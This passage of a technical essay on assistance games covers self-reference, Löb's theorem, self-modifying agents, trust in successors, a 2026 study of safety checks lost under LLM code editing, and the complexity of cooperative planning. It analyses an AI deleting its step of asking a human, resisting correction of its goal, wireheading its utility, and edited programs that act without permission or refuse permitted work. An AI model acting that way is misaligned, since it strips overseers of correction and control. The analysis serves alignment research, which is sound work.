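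If a robot did have such a list, and the truth was on it, the robot could learn to predict Harriet without being told her policy. It would even learn how she reacts as her view of the robot changes. This would remove one of the strongest assumptions in the standard game, that the players have coordinated on a pair of policies in advance. But a real robot would have to use approximations, and the convergence theorem doesn't apply to a list that only comes close to the truth.

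The robot also needs more than accurate predictions of Harriet's behaviour to know what she wants. It doesn't observe its reward in an assistance game, so even with perfect predictions it would still rely on its designer's assumptions about how her behaviour relates to her preferences. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues study do observe their reward as part of what they perceive, so if they predict their perceptions accurately, they also predict their reward accurately.

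Better prediction also wouldn't help with Carey's sign error, because that error affects how the robot values outcomes. A robot with this error that could predict Harriet perfectly would know when she was about to order a shutdown, so it could more easily stay out of the button state.

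## A robot that reasons about itself and can change itself

In an assistance game the robot's policy is a free variable, so a theorist can plug in any policy and compare the results. A physical robot can't treat its own policy this way, because its program is already running when it chooses. If it knows that program, it may be able to work out its next action in advance.

This makes it hard to say what the other actions would have been worth. Suppose the robot is certain that it will ask Harriet about the hotel, and it wants to compare this with booking at once. The usual method is to look up the probability of each outcome given that the robot books:

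$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{book}) = \frac{P(\text{outcome and book})}{P(\text{book})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

The robot gives booking a probability of zero, so the formula has no answer.

### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how badly an agent's reasoning about itself can go wrong. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent and its world are short programs, and the agent knows the code of both. The world pays out whichever bill the agent takes. Before choosing, the agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$", where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

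It seems obvious that this agent will take the 10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the 5. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a system of logic can prove that, if it had a proof of some sentence $P$, then $P$ would be true. Then it can prove $P$. In symbols, with $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable":

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

Let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

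1. Suppose $P$ is provable. The agent searches for long enough to find the proof, and since 5 is more than 0, it takes the 5.
2. The first half of $P$ is then true, because the agent takes the 5 and gets 5. The second half is true as well, because logic counts an "if" sentence as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the 10.
3. So if $P$ is provable, it is true. The agent's own logic can follow these steps, which means it can prove $\Box P \to P$.
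4. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The logic is valid and $P$ is true. The fault is in the agent's design, because the agent treats "if I take the 10, I get 0" as a forecast of what would happen if it took the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of proof spurious. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because a longer search makes the agent more likely to find such a proof.

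The details of the design matter a good deal. If the agent took the 5 by default and needed a proof to take the 10, the same reasoning would lead it to the 10. An agent that looks for short proofs first, and then takes whichever bill comes out better, also gets the 10, because the true facts about this world have very short proofs. But spurious proofs stay short when the world becomes harder to predict, and honest ones don't. Nor does the problem need unlimited computing power. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and speed. (Critch put it to good use, to show that programs able to write proofs about one another can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.)

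### Would the robot still ask?

The same thing can happen to a robot deciding whether to defer. Suppose a cautious designer makes asking Harriet the default and lets the robot book without asking only if it can prove that booking is worth more. Let $P$ be "if the robot books, the expected value is 10, and if it asks, the expected value is 0". If $P$ were provable, the robot would find the proof and book. $P$ would then be true, because booking is worth 10 and the claim about asking is vacuously true when the robot doesn't ask. By Löb's theorem $P$ is provable, so the robot books. It could also prove that asking is worth 18, but it is designed to act on any proof that favours booking. If booking were the default and asking required the proof, the same argument would make the robot always ask.

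This problem is a small threat to the robots people are likely to build, because those robots probably won't make decisions by searching for proofs about their own code. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect intelligent machines to get stuck this way either. They think the problem shows that nobody has a good account of what it means to evaluate an action one isn't going to take. The robot in an assistance game avoids the difficulty because its model lists a payoff for each move and contains no copy of its own program.

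One proposed fix similarly keeps the agent's code out of the axioms of its proof system. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* pointed out that this brings back the Cartesian barrier. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes another fix, in which the agent must be willing to defy any proof that it will take a particular action. A robot built this way would book the hotel if it ever proved that it was going to ask. If its logic proves only true statements, it never finds such a proof and never has to defy one. But this also means that the robot cannot prove that it will defer. Someone else would have to prove it, using assumptions that the robot's logic lacks.

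A robot that learns from its own record can get into similar trouble even if it doesn't use logic. Suppose it has nearly always booked without asking, and has asked only the few times a hardware fault had scrambled its plans. The fault made those occasions go badly, but the robot's records link the bad outcomes only to asking. It therefore keeps booking without asking and never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake.

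The standard remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at random, at moments it can't predict. This is awkward for a robot that should defer, since it would have to try booking without permission. Random trials can also mislead the robot, because Harriet might forgive one unauthorised booking as a glitch but get rid of a robot that made a habit of it. In its trials, the robot would only see her forgive the booking. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a security guard who might benefit from a single unpredictable theft but not from being the kind of person who steals.

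### Giving the robot an action that rewrites it

The standard game keeps the robot's policy out of the state. To study self-modification, we can put it there. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, did this for agents in general. In their model every action has two parts:

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\ \pi_{t+1})$$

The first part, $\check{a}_t$, is what the agent does in the world. The second part names the policy that will choose its next action. An agent that names its current policy does not modify itself. In another version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function (which plays the role of the reward), and its next policy is optimal for that function.

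The model also covers accidental changes to the robot's policy, such as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. Ordinary learning doesn't count as a change, because the policy stays the same.

What an agent does with this power depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

| Kind of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow later | What it does |
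| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its present policy or its new one (the result is the same) | Gives itself a utility function that scores everything as 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | Is indifferent to rewriting itself, and may do so by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | The policy it will actually have | Makes only harmless changes |

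The hedonistic agent gets the highest possible total, $1/(1-\gamma)$, without achieving anything. In one of the paper's examples, a chess program exploits a bug in its text interface to set its own utility to 1, and then only needs to make sure that nobody changes it back.

The ignorant agent is the one to worry about in assistance games. Everitt and colleagues remark that agents built with a dualistic picture of the world are typically ignorant, and the robot in the standard game has that picture. Suppose its settings include a command that deletes the step in which it asks Harriet. The robot predicts its future bookings with its present program, which asks, so it expects 18 per booking whether or not it gives the command. It is therefore indifferent to the command, and would give it if doing so were slightly convenient.

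A realistic robot foresees that it would book without asking from then on, which would lower the value of each booking from 18 to 10, so it leaves the command alone. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal by its original utility function.

The proof is by induction. Suppose that the agent, acting optimally so far, adopts a policy that does worse than the original after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so adopting this policy lowers its expected utility. Keeping the original policy would have been strictly better, which contradicts the assumption that the agent was acting optimally. (The result covers only situations that the agent actually reaches. A new policy could contain terrible instructions for situations that never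 come up.)

The theorem doesn't need a penalty for self-modification. This is convenient, because some changes are good, such as a faster program that makes the same decisions. But it does need several other conditions:

- The agent correctly predicts how each rewrite would change its later behaviour.
- It judges that behaviour by its present utility function.
- It always finds the best action.
- Its utility and its predictions about the world don't depend on which program it is running.

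The last condition is doubtful for a physical robot. If Harriet can read the robot's code, rewriting that code may change how she treats the robot, even before it acts differently.

"Harmless" here also means harmless by the agent's own beliefs and its original goal. If the designers want to correct a mistake in that goal, a realistic agent will resist. Some designs learn by repeatedly replacing the utility function. A realistic agent built this way would rewrite itself to stop learning, because its current function gives it no reason to want a different one. An assistance game avoids this second problem because learning changes only the robot's belief about $\theta$. The robot could still resist an engineer who wanted to change its prior or correct the sign error in Carey's example.

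### When the robot is slightly imperfect

The theorem is about perfect reasoners. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies how much a slightly imperfect agent could lose in the same model. The table gives an upper limit on the loss for each of the four kinds of imperfection the paper considers. The loss is the value the agent fails to obtain from step $t$ onwards. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 an agent can lose at most 100.

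| Imperfection | Limit on the loss | Limit when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its choices fall short of the best total value by up to $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$, up to a maximum of $1/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.001 at first, 1 after about 690 steps, 100 after about 1,150 |
| Its utility function is off by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step | $\dfrac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.2 at every step |
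| The probabilities it gives to what it will observe next are off by up to $\varepsilon$ | $\dfrac{2}{1-\gamma} - \dfrac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | About 18 at every step |
| It discounts the future by $\gamma$ when the right factor is $\gamma^*$ | About $\dfrac{2(\gamma^*)^k - 1}{1-\gamma^*}$, where $k$ is the number of steps in which $\gamma^k$ falls to one half | About 87 at every step, if it uses 0.9 when 0.99 is right |

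Only the loss from imperfect optimisation grows over time, and it grows exponentially. An agent that optimises perfectly but has wrong beliefs or goals will not adopt a policy that looks worse to it, so its later versions are no worse than the first. An agent that optimises imperfectly can adopt a worse policy by mistake, so its later versions can be worse than the first.

The hotel example shows why. Suppose the robot has the right beliefs and a discount factor of 0.99, and is considering a rewrite that deletes the question to Harriet from the thousandth booking onwards. The deletion will then lose 8 per booking, which is a discounted total of 800 as of the thousandth booking. Discounted back to today, that loss is $800 \times 0.99^{999}$, or about 0.035, so a planner with an error of 0.04 could accept the rewrite. In general, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$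 at the start, so an agent that tolerates an error of $\varepsilon$ can accept any $\delta$ up to $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$.

The loss can also be concentrated in a rare event, as it can for any policy judged by its average. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot might adopt a policy of behaving as badly as possible forever once it makes some observation that has a one-in-100,000 chance of occurring.

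Tětek and colleagues prove that an agent could do this badly in the worst case, not that a typical one would. The loss as seen from the start never exceeds $\varepsilon$, so anyone who really cares less about the distant future has little reason to object. The result matters if the discount factor is there only to make planning easier and people care about the thousandth booking as much as the first.

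Discounting contributes as much to this result as self-modification does. Tětek and colleagues compare the self-modifying agent with one that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in every situation it might meet. A fixed policy that meets this standard only on the first day could perform just as badly on the thousandth. Self-modification matters because it can remove the decision procedure that would have kept later choices close to the best.

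The constant losses in the other three rows can still be large. If the robot's probabilities are off by one per cent instead of a tenth of a per cent, the limit on the loss rises from 18 to 99.5, and the true worst case is at least half that limit. Tětek and colleagues leave out any way for people to correct the agent, and they describe their result as a further argument for research on making such correction work.

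### Deleting the question

A wrong belief can make a robot rewrite itself even if it reasons perfectly. Suppose, as before, that each new hotel is worth anything from −40 to +60 to Harriet, but the robot is certain that the value lies between 20 and 60. It expects Harriet to approve every hotel, so it calculates that asking her and booking without asking are each worth 40 on average.

Now suppose that each question takes time worth 0.5. The robot calculates that a program without the question would save 0.5 on every booking and lose nothing, so it permanently deletes the question. But asking was worth 18, and booking at once is worth 10. Harriet loses 8 and saves 0.5 on each booking, a net loss of 7.5.

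This robot is realistic in the sense of Everitt and colleagues. It foresees exactly how the new program will behave, judges that behavior by its present goal and picks the best option. The theorem guarantees only that the change is harmless according to the robot's beliefs. The loss stays at 7.5 per booking, as Tětek and colleagues would predict.

A robot that couldn't rewrite itself would also stop asking, but if an engineer later corrected its belief, it would work out the values again and go back to asking. The rewritten robot has no step left that could use the correction. It has also cut off the best evidence of its mistake. If it had kept asking, Harriet would have said no 40 per cent of the time, and the chance of ten approvals in a row would have been only 0.6 per cent.

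Even a little doubt can make asking worthwhile. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 1 per cent to the wide range from −40 to +60, and a question costs 0.1. Asking about a single booking isn't worthwhile, because the expected value of the veto is only 1 per cent of 8, or 0.08. But asking about the first ten bookings costs at most 1 and would almost certainly reveal whether the wide range is the right one. If it is, the robot gains 7.9 on every later booking. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected value of these later gains is about 7, so a robot that plans ahead keeps the question for at least a while.

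So a rewrite raises the stakes of leaving the truth out of the robot's hypotheses.

### Robbie Mark I and Robbie Mark II

A robot can also build another robot. On page 209 of *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines that Robbie Mark I knows it is too limited to satisfy Harriet's preferences perfectly and builds a more intelligent Robbie Mark II. If Mark I knows her preferences, it has a reason to build that knowledge into Mark II, because Mark II will then satisfy them better. Russell suggests that if Mark I is unsure of her preferences, it should pass on its uncertainty.

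In the hotel example, Mark I believes that the hotel is worth between −40 and +60. If it gives Mark II only its best estimate, +10, Mark II will be certain that the hotel is good and book it, which is worth 10. If Mark I passes on the whole range, Mark II will ask Harriet, which is worth 18. Mark I therefore has the same reason to pass on its uncertainty as it has to ask Harriet itself. By the same logic, if Mark I is wrongly certain that the value is between 20 and 60, it will pass on that mistake.

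Russell therefore raises the hope that a chain of ever more intelligent machines might be safe, but gives two reasons for caution. One is that Mark I can't fully predict Mark II, because Mark II is by assumption more advanced. The other, which he thinks is more serious, is that nobody has a clear mathematical definition of what it means for a real machine to have a purpose.

Russell's example is AlphaGo, which seems to have the purpose of winning. Yet when it calculates that a perfect opponent would beat it, it plays more or less at random instead of setting traps. It also makes mistakes when the best move is too hard to calculate, and in those games it might behave exactly like a machine whose purpose was to give its opponent an exciting game. Russell concludes that arguments beginning "suppose that robot R has purpose P" can build intuition but can't lead to theorems about real machines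 (p. 210). This difficulty doesn't arise in the model of Everitt and colleagues, because every agent has an explicit utility function.

### Why the robot can't verify its successor

The prediction problem is easier to study. Mark I needs to trust Mark II to use its greater intelligence for the right goal, without knowing exactly what Mark II will do. Researchers call this Vingean reflection. People do something like it when they plan a driving route through a new city and trust their future selves to work out each turn of the wheel.

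Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a robot that trusts only proofs. It has a safe fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component called the suggester. The suggester can propose an action along with a proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The robot checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it uses the fallback. This seems to let the robot use the suggester safely even if the suggester is unreliable.

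Now the suggester proposes replacing the robot with a successor of the same design. The successor will also act only on proofs, so it seems easy to show that it will do at least as well as its fallback. The argument would go: whatever the successor does, it will have a proof that this is a good idea, so it will be a good idea. But this requires the robot to accept, for every relevant statement $\varphi$,

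$$\Box_{T'}\,\varphi \to \varphi$$

where $T'$ is the successor's system of logic. In words, whatever the successor can prove is true.

The robot can't accept this if the successor uses the same logic. If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", the formula amounts to the claim that the logic never proves a contradiction, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, the robot can also prove any $\varphi$ for which it accepts the formula. Accepting the formula in general would therefore let it prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. The robot has to either reject a successor that shares its logic or be able to prove almost anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

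Realistic agents avoid the obstacle only because the 2016 model assumes they know exactly what every possible successor would do. A robot with that ability wouldn't need to trust its successor's reasoning. Mark I lacks that ability, which is the reason for building Mark II.

A robot that trusts its successor without proof can put off its goal forever, as Fallenstein and Soares show with the procrastination paradox. Suppose a robot wants a button pressed and doesn't mind when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it can safely do nothing. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

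One partial solution is for a robot to start with a strong system of logic and give each successor a slightly weaker one, which it can prove reliable. But a robot that starts seven levels up can approve only seven rewrites this way. A more promising construction uses an infinite sequence of systems, so that the rewriting can go on indefinitely. Each system can prove the next one reliable, but only for certain kinds of statement, such as "up to time $t$, the AI does not destroy the world", which a computation can settle for each $t$. "The robot asks before each of its first $t$ bookings" would also qualify if a program could simulate the robot and its surroundings.

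Researchers disagree about how much this matters for machines that don't reason by proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AI's recent successes came from moving away from logic and towards statistical learning. Fallenstein and Soares agree that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they consider it a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's code. They expect self-improving systems to use it when they need very high confidence. They add that a system built on probabilities instead of proofs ran into nearly the same form of the procrastination paradox.

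The obstacle extends beyond proof-searching robots. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most models of agents in game theory and computer science use the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once an agent can reason about its own reasoning. The paper offers two replacements that avoid this problem.

Reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices that let an agent include itself among its hypotheses, don't help much with the problem of trusting a cleverer successor, because they let the agent foresee the output of any computation, including the successor's. The forum post *Seeking Collaborators* observes that trusting someone is easy when you can foresee everything they will do. Demski and Garrabrant report that results on Vingean reflection so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as agents that stop at a result they consider good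 enough.

### Programs that rewrite programs

Developers of self-improving AI mostly rely on tests instead of proofs. A language model edits an agent's code, the new version goes through a series of tests, and the best version becomes the starting point for more edits. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to a safety check under this process, and its central case closely resembles the deleted question.

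The original program checks whether it has permission before every protected action. An edited version saves time by storing the answer and checking again only when the version number on its access token changes. It passes every test. Then the rules change so that permission also depends on a grant further up the chain. Someone can now withdraw that grant without changing the version number, and the edited program will keep acting without permission. The original program still works because it checks every time.

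In the first experiment, three language models edited programs for four generations, with full testing each time, before the researchers introduced the new rule. This produced 72 program histories. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 became unsafe under the new rule. The programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to refuse permitted work. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct, as did every original program.

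When the system kept editing its current unsafe program, it soon fixed the fault. Unsafe programs lasted longer in systems that keep an archive of past programs and run the one with the best score. In 48 further histories, 22 unsafe programs stayed in use through a hundred rounds of editing because of their old scores, although every one of those archives contained a correct program. Retesting the archived programs under the new rule led to a correct choice in all 48 cases, but 6 of the 48 chosen programs proved unsafe on separate tests that combined events in new ways.

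Zhang and colleagues also found that detecting a failure isn't enough to stop it. Some systems keep the current program whenever every proposed replacement fails, even if the current program has failed too. In tests on 42 faulty programs, all of GPT-5.6 Sol's proposals failed in 6 cases and all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failed in 8. In all of these cases, keeping the current program left an unsafe one running, and going back to the original restored safety. Repairs also worked better when models edited the original program instead of the faulty one. After six generations of repairs by three other models, 14 of 42 programs were still unsafe when the models had worked from the faulty version, compared with 1 when they had worked from the original.

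The systems could be safe without giving up the gains. Those that tested every new program in full, or went back to an earlier program that passed the current tests, ended with fully correct programs in the main experiment. They still reduced the resources needed to run the programs by more than 43 per cent on average, not counting the resources used for testing.

The editors in this study were separate models told to reduce cost or tidy the code, and the researchers chose the rule change that exposed the fault. The results therefore show how a safety check can disappear, but give little idea of how often this happens in practice. The study also didn't include a robot that is unsure what anyone wants. But an editor that removed the check made the same mistake as the hotel robot. The check looked useless in every case the tests covered, just as asking looked useless for every value between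 20 and 60.

Like the design that Fallenstein and Soares studied, Zhang and colleagues' remedy has an untrusted source of suggestions, a verifier and a safe fallback. It replaces proofs with tests, which avoids the Löbian obstacle because nobody has to prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. But the tests give assurance only about what they cover, and someone has to rerun them whenever the world changes.

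## Computing the optimal policy

The hotel robot has three moves, so anyone can work out the best one by hand. Most assistance games are far too large for that. The safety proofs describe a robot that already has its optimal policy, but a physical robot, or the people who build it, must first compute that policy.

### Why private information is expensive

Solving a cooperative game means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected reward. The obvious method is to try every pair. Suppose two players cooperate for ten steps, and at each step each of them privately sees a 0 or a 1 and then chooses between two actions. Each player must choose an action for each of 2,046 possible histories, so each has $2^{2046}$ policies, or about $10^{616}$.

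A single agent with the same observations has just as many policies, but it can avoid listing them. It works out how likely each hidden state is, given what it has seen, and picks the best action for that belief. This single-agent problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Two players who have seen different things can't do this separately, because the value of one player's action depends on what the other does, which depends on observations the first player never sees.

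Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the general problem is NEXP-complete for two or more players. This puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer could check in exponential time. No algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. For a problem of size 10, exponential time might mean $2^{10}$ steps, about a thousand, and doubly exponential time $2^{2^{10}}$, about $10^{308}$. POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, and exact algorithms for them need "only" exponential time. (Both results are for games with fewer steps than states.)

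The proof turns the problem of whether tiles can be fitted together to fill a large grid into a short game. Chance picks two cells of the grid and tells each player about one of them. Each player then names a tile for that cell, and they avoid a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one valid tiling. Since neither knows the other's cell, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they agreed on a complete valid tiling beforehand. On a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, telling the players their cells takes 40 steps, but planning for the game requires determining whether more than a million tiles can fit together.

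According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), a simple decision problem for two agents is NP-hard even when one agent has only two actions and the other has three.

### One planner in place of two players

In an assistance game, the only private information is $\theta$, which Harriet learns once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to turn the game into a single-agent problem, using a control-theory method described in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012).

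A hypothetical coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives Harriet a rule $\delta$ that lists her action for each possible $\theta$. Harriet takes the action listed for her own $\theta$. The coordinator sees her action and issues the next instructions.

The coordinator can do exactly as well as the best pair of players. It can copy any pair of policies by telling Harriet and the robot to do what those policies prescribe after the history so far. Conversely, the players can copy any coordinator, because its instructions depend only on things they both see.

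The coordinator is a single agent, and only $\theta$ is hidden from it. Its problem therefore has $|S| \times |\Theta|$ states, the number of world states times the number of reward parameters. In a general cooperative game, the coordinator's belief must also cover what each player privately remembers, as *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) describes. In the game of 0s and 1s, each player would have 1,024 possible memories after ten steps and twice as many after eleven.

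A POMDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the agent's belief. Here the belief is about $\theta$, and after Harriet takes action $a^H$ it changes by Bayes's rule:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta) = a^H]}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta') = a^H]}$$

$\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the rule prescribes the action Harriet took, and 0 if it doesn't. So the robot can rule out every $\theta$ that would have led her to act differently, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Therefore, some optimal policy pair depends only on the current state and the robot's belief.

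This helps a robot with finite memory, since under the standard definition its policy takes the complete history as input. But the belief can also be enormous. No computer could store a separate probability for every possible goal in the Minecraft task. And forgetting the history is safe only if the robot's model is right. The robot that was certain a paperclip is worth at least 25¢ could have discovered its mistake from a record of Harriet's ten refusals, but not from the resulting belief alone.

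The coordinator's problem is still hard, because its actions now include rules for Harriet. There are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ of these rules, and each can be paired with any of the robot's $|A^R|$ actions. Harriet has three actions in the paperclip game, so if a paperclip is worth a whole number of cents from 0 to 100, she has $3^{101}$ possible rules, or about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the reduced problem may be very challenging.

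### Solving the paperclip game by hand

In an endnote on page 316, Russell solves the paperclip game without going through $10^{48}$ rules. He uses iterated best response, a method in which each player adjusts to the other in turn.

The computation starts with a Harriet who makes whichever item is worth more to her. As before, the robot makes 90 staples if she makes two staples, and 90 paperclips if she makes two paperclips. The 90 staples are worth $67.50, compared with $50 for 50 of each item. If she makes one of each, both items are worth 50¢, and the robot makes 50 of each.

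Now find Harriet's best reply to that robot. If a paperclip is worth $\theta$ dollars, her choices, together with the robot's responses, are worth:

- $92(1-\theta)$ if she makes two staples;
- $51$ if she makes one of each;
- $92\,\theta$ if she makes two paperclips.

One of each is best when 51 is the largest of these values, which happens when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 44.6¢ and 55.4¢.

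The robot now infers from two staples that a paperclip is worth between 0 and 44.6¢, with an average of 22.3¢. At that average, 90 staples are worth about $69.95, which is still more than 50 of each. The robot's other responses also stay the same. Neither player can now improve by changing strategy alone, so the process stops.

### Using the wrong code

When iterated best response stops, it shows only that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If Harriet makes two staples to ask for paperclips and two paperclips to ask for staples, and the robot knows this, she loses a little on the items she makes herself, but the robot makes 90 of the item she wants. With thresholds of about 44.3¢ and 55.7¢, neither player can gain by departing from this mirrored code alone. The mirrored code is therefore a second equilibrium, although Russell writes on page 195 that the game has only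 one. Iterated best response would stay at this equilibrium if it started there.

The trouble comes when the players use different codes. The table shows the average total reward over all values of $\theta$.

| Harriet | Robot | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the ordinary code | Uses the ordinary code | $69.27 |
| Uses the mirrored code | Uses the mirrored code | $68.28 |
| Uses the ordinary code | Ignores her and makes 50 of each | $51.49 |
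| Uses the ordinary code | Uses the mirrored code | $24.80 |

The mismatch costs $44.47, almost two thirds of the total, and leaves Harriet much worse off than she would be with a robot that ignores her, even though each player is following half of a good solution.

Smaller mismatches can be harmless. If Harriet makes the more valuable item while the robot expects the 44.6¢ threshold, the average reward is $69, a loss of 27¢. The robot draws a slightly wrong conclusion about $\theta$ but takes the same actions. Few people would ask for paperclips by making staples, so a robot with any experience of people would expect the ordinary code.

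In other games, it is less obvious how the human should signal her goal. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solve a game in which a human and a robot cook either a sandwich or a soup. The robot starts by preparing meat, which both recipes need. In the optimal solution, a human who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Doing nothing is a clearer signal than preparing bread, because both recipes need bread. A robot that hadn't solved the same game might mistake this signal for slowness.

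So it makes little sense to call the robot's policy optimal without saying which human policy goes with it. The belief also depends on Harriet's rule $\delta$, which appears in its formula. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap by distinguishing between computing an optimal pair of policies and solving the game, which for a real robot also means coping with uncertainty about the other player's strategy.

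### Letting Harriet's knowledge do the work

Most of the coordinator's computation goes into choosing rules for Harriet. Malik and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that Harriet knows $\theta$. Once the planner has fixed how the robot would respond to each of her actions, it can find her best action for each $\theta$ by comparing a few numbers.

In the paperclip game, the robot has 27 possible plans, since it can respond to each of Harriet's three actions in three ways. For each plan, the planner compares Harriet's three actions at each of 101 values of $\theta$. This takes $27 \times 3 \times 101 = 8{,}181$ calculations, instead of checking $10^{48}$ rules.

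For longer games, the planner works backwards from the last step. Let $\sigma$ be a plan in which the robot takes action $a^R$ now and follows plan $v(a^H)$ after seeing Harriet do $a^H$. Its value is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = R(s;\theta) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\;\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s',\theta)$$

Adding a maximum over Harriet's action $a^H$ inside the standard Bellman update for a POMDP lets the planner consider only $|A^R|$ actions at each step, which reduces the computation per step by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$. Malik and colleagues prove that the modified update preserves optimality, since the planner discards only actions that Harriet wouldn't choose.

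In tests with two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took about 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11, making it about 3,500 times faster. With four recipes the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved games with up to six recipes in less than half a second. Approximate versions of the new method handled a game of about $10^{10}$ states.

The method applies to assistance games in general, although only small ones are practical to solve exactly. Harriet doesn't have to be perfectly rational, but the planner must know how her choices depend on the value of each action. In simulations, human-robot pairs cooked the right meal more than 90 per cent of the time when the human taught the robot, averaged over robots with different models of her. When she acted as if she were alone, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, and about 40 per cent if she also chose imperfectly.

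The robot must still have a true description of the game and a finished plan before the first move. The plan's value has an entry for every combination of $s$ and $\theta$, so this method is also impractical when the set of goals is huge.

### Games that one action can settle

In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac described a class of games that a robot can solve exactly while playing. In their example, a robot helps build a shape from four blocks, two of which already form a tower. For the wide shape, both remaining blocks go at the side, and for the tall shape, one goes at the side and one on top. Harriet places one block, then the robot places the other. The score is +1 for each block in a right place and −1 for each in a wrong one.

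Suppose the robot starts with a 20 per cent belief that Harriet wants the wide shape. A literal robot assumes that she ignores it and is equally likely to choose any placement that suits her. If she puts her block at the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises only to one third, so it puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. It also completes the tall shape if she puts her block on top, so a Harriet who wants the wide shape cannot stop it.

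A pragmatic robot expects Harriet to think one step further. If she wanted the tall shape, she would have put her block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean she wants the wide shape. This inference works for any initial belief that gives both shapes some probability.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning yields an optimal pair for the whole game, however long, if two conditions hold. Each goal must have signalling actions that no other goal shares, and signalling must not leave the team with less than it could achieve if the robot knew the goal. Given the value of each move under each goal, the calculation takes time proportional to $|\Theta| \times |A^H| \times |A^R|$.

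The first condition means that there can't be more goals than human actions. The paperclip game fails it because the game has three actions and a continuous range of $\theta$. The game also fails the second condition, since a Harriet who slightly prefers staples has to give up a little reward to ask for 50 of each.

The guarantee also assumes that both players reason in this way, with perfect rationality as the limiting case. For the robot with the 20 per cent belief, the average rewards work out as follows:

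| | Harriet signals | Harriet ignores the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pragmatic robot | 2 | 1.2 |
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |

So if Harriet doesn't signal, the pragmatic robot does worse on average than the literal robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention earlier work that raised this kind of worry, and reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, which gives her more control over the outcome even if the robot's model of her is inaccurate. The example supports their point about control, because the literal robot gets its average of 1.6 by always building the tall shape, even when Harriet wants the wide one.

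### Learning to cooperate by playing

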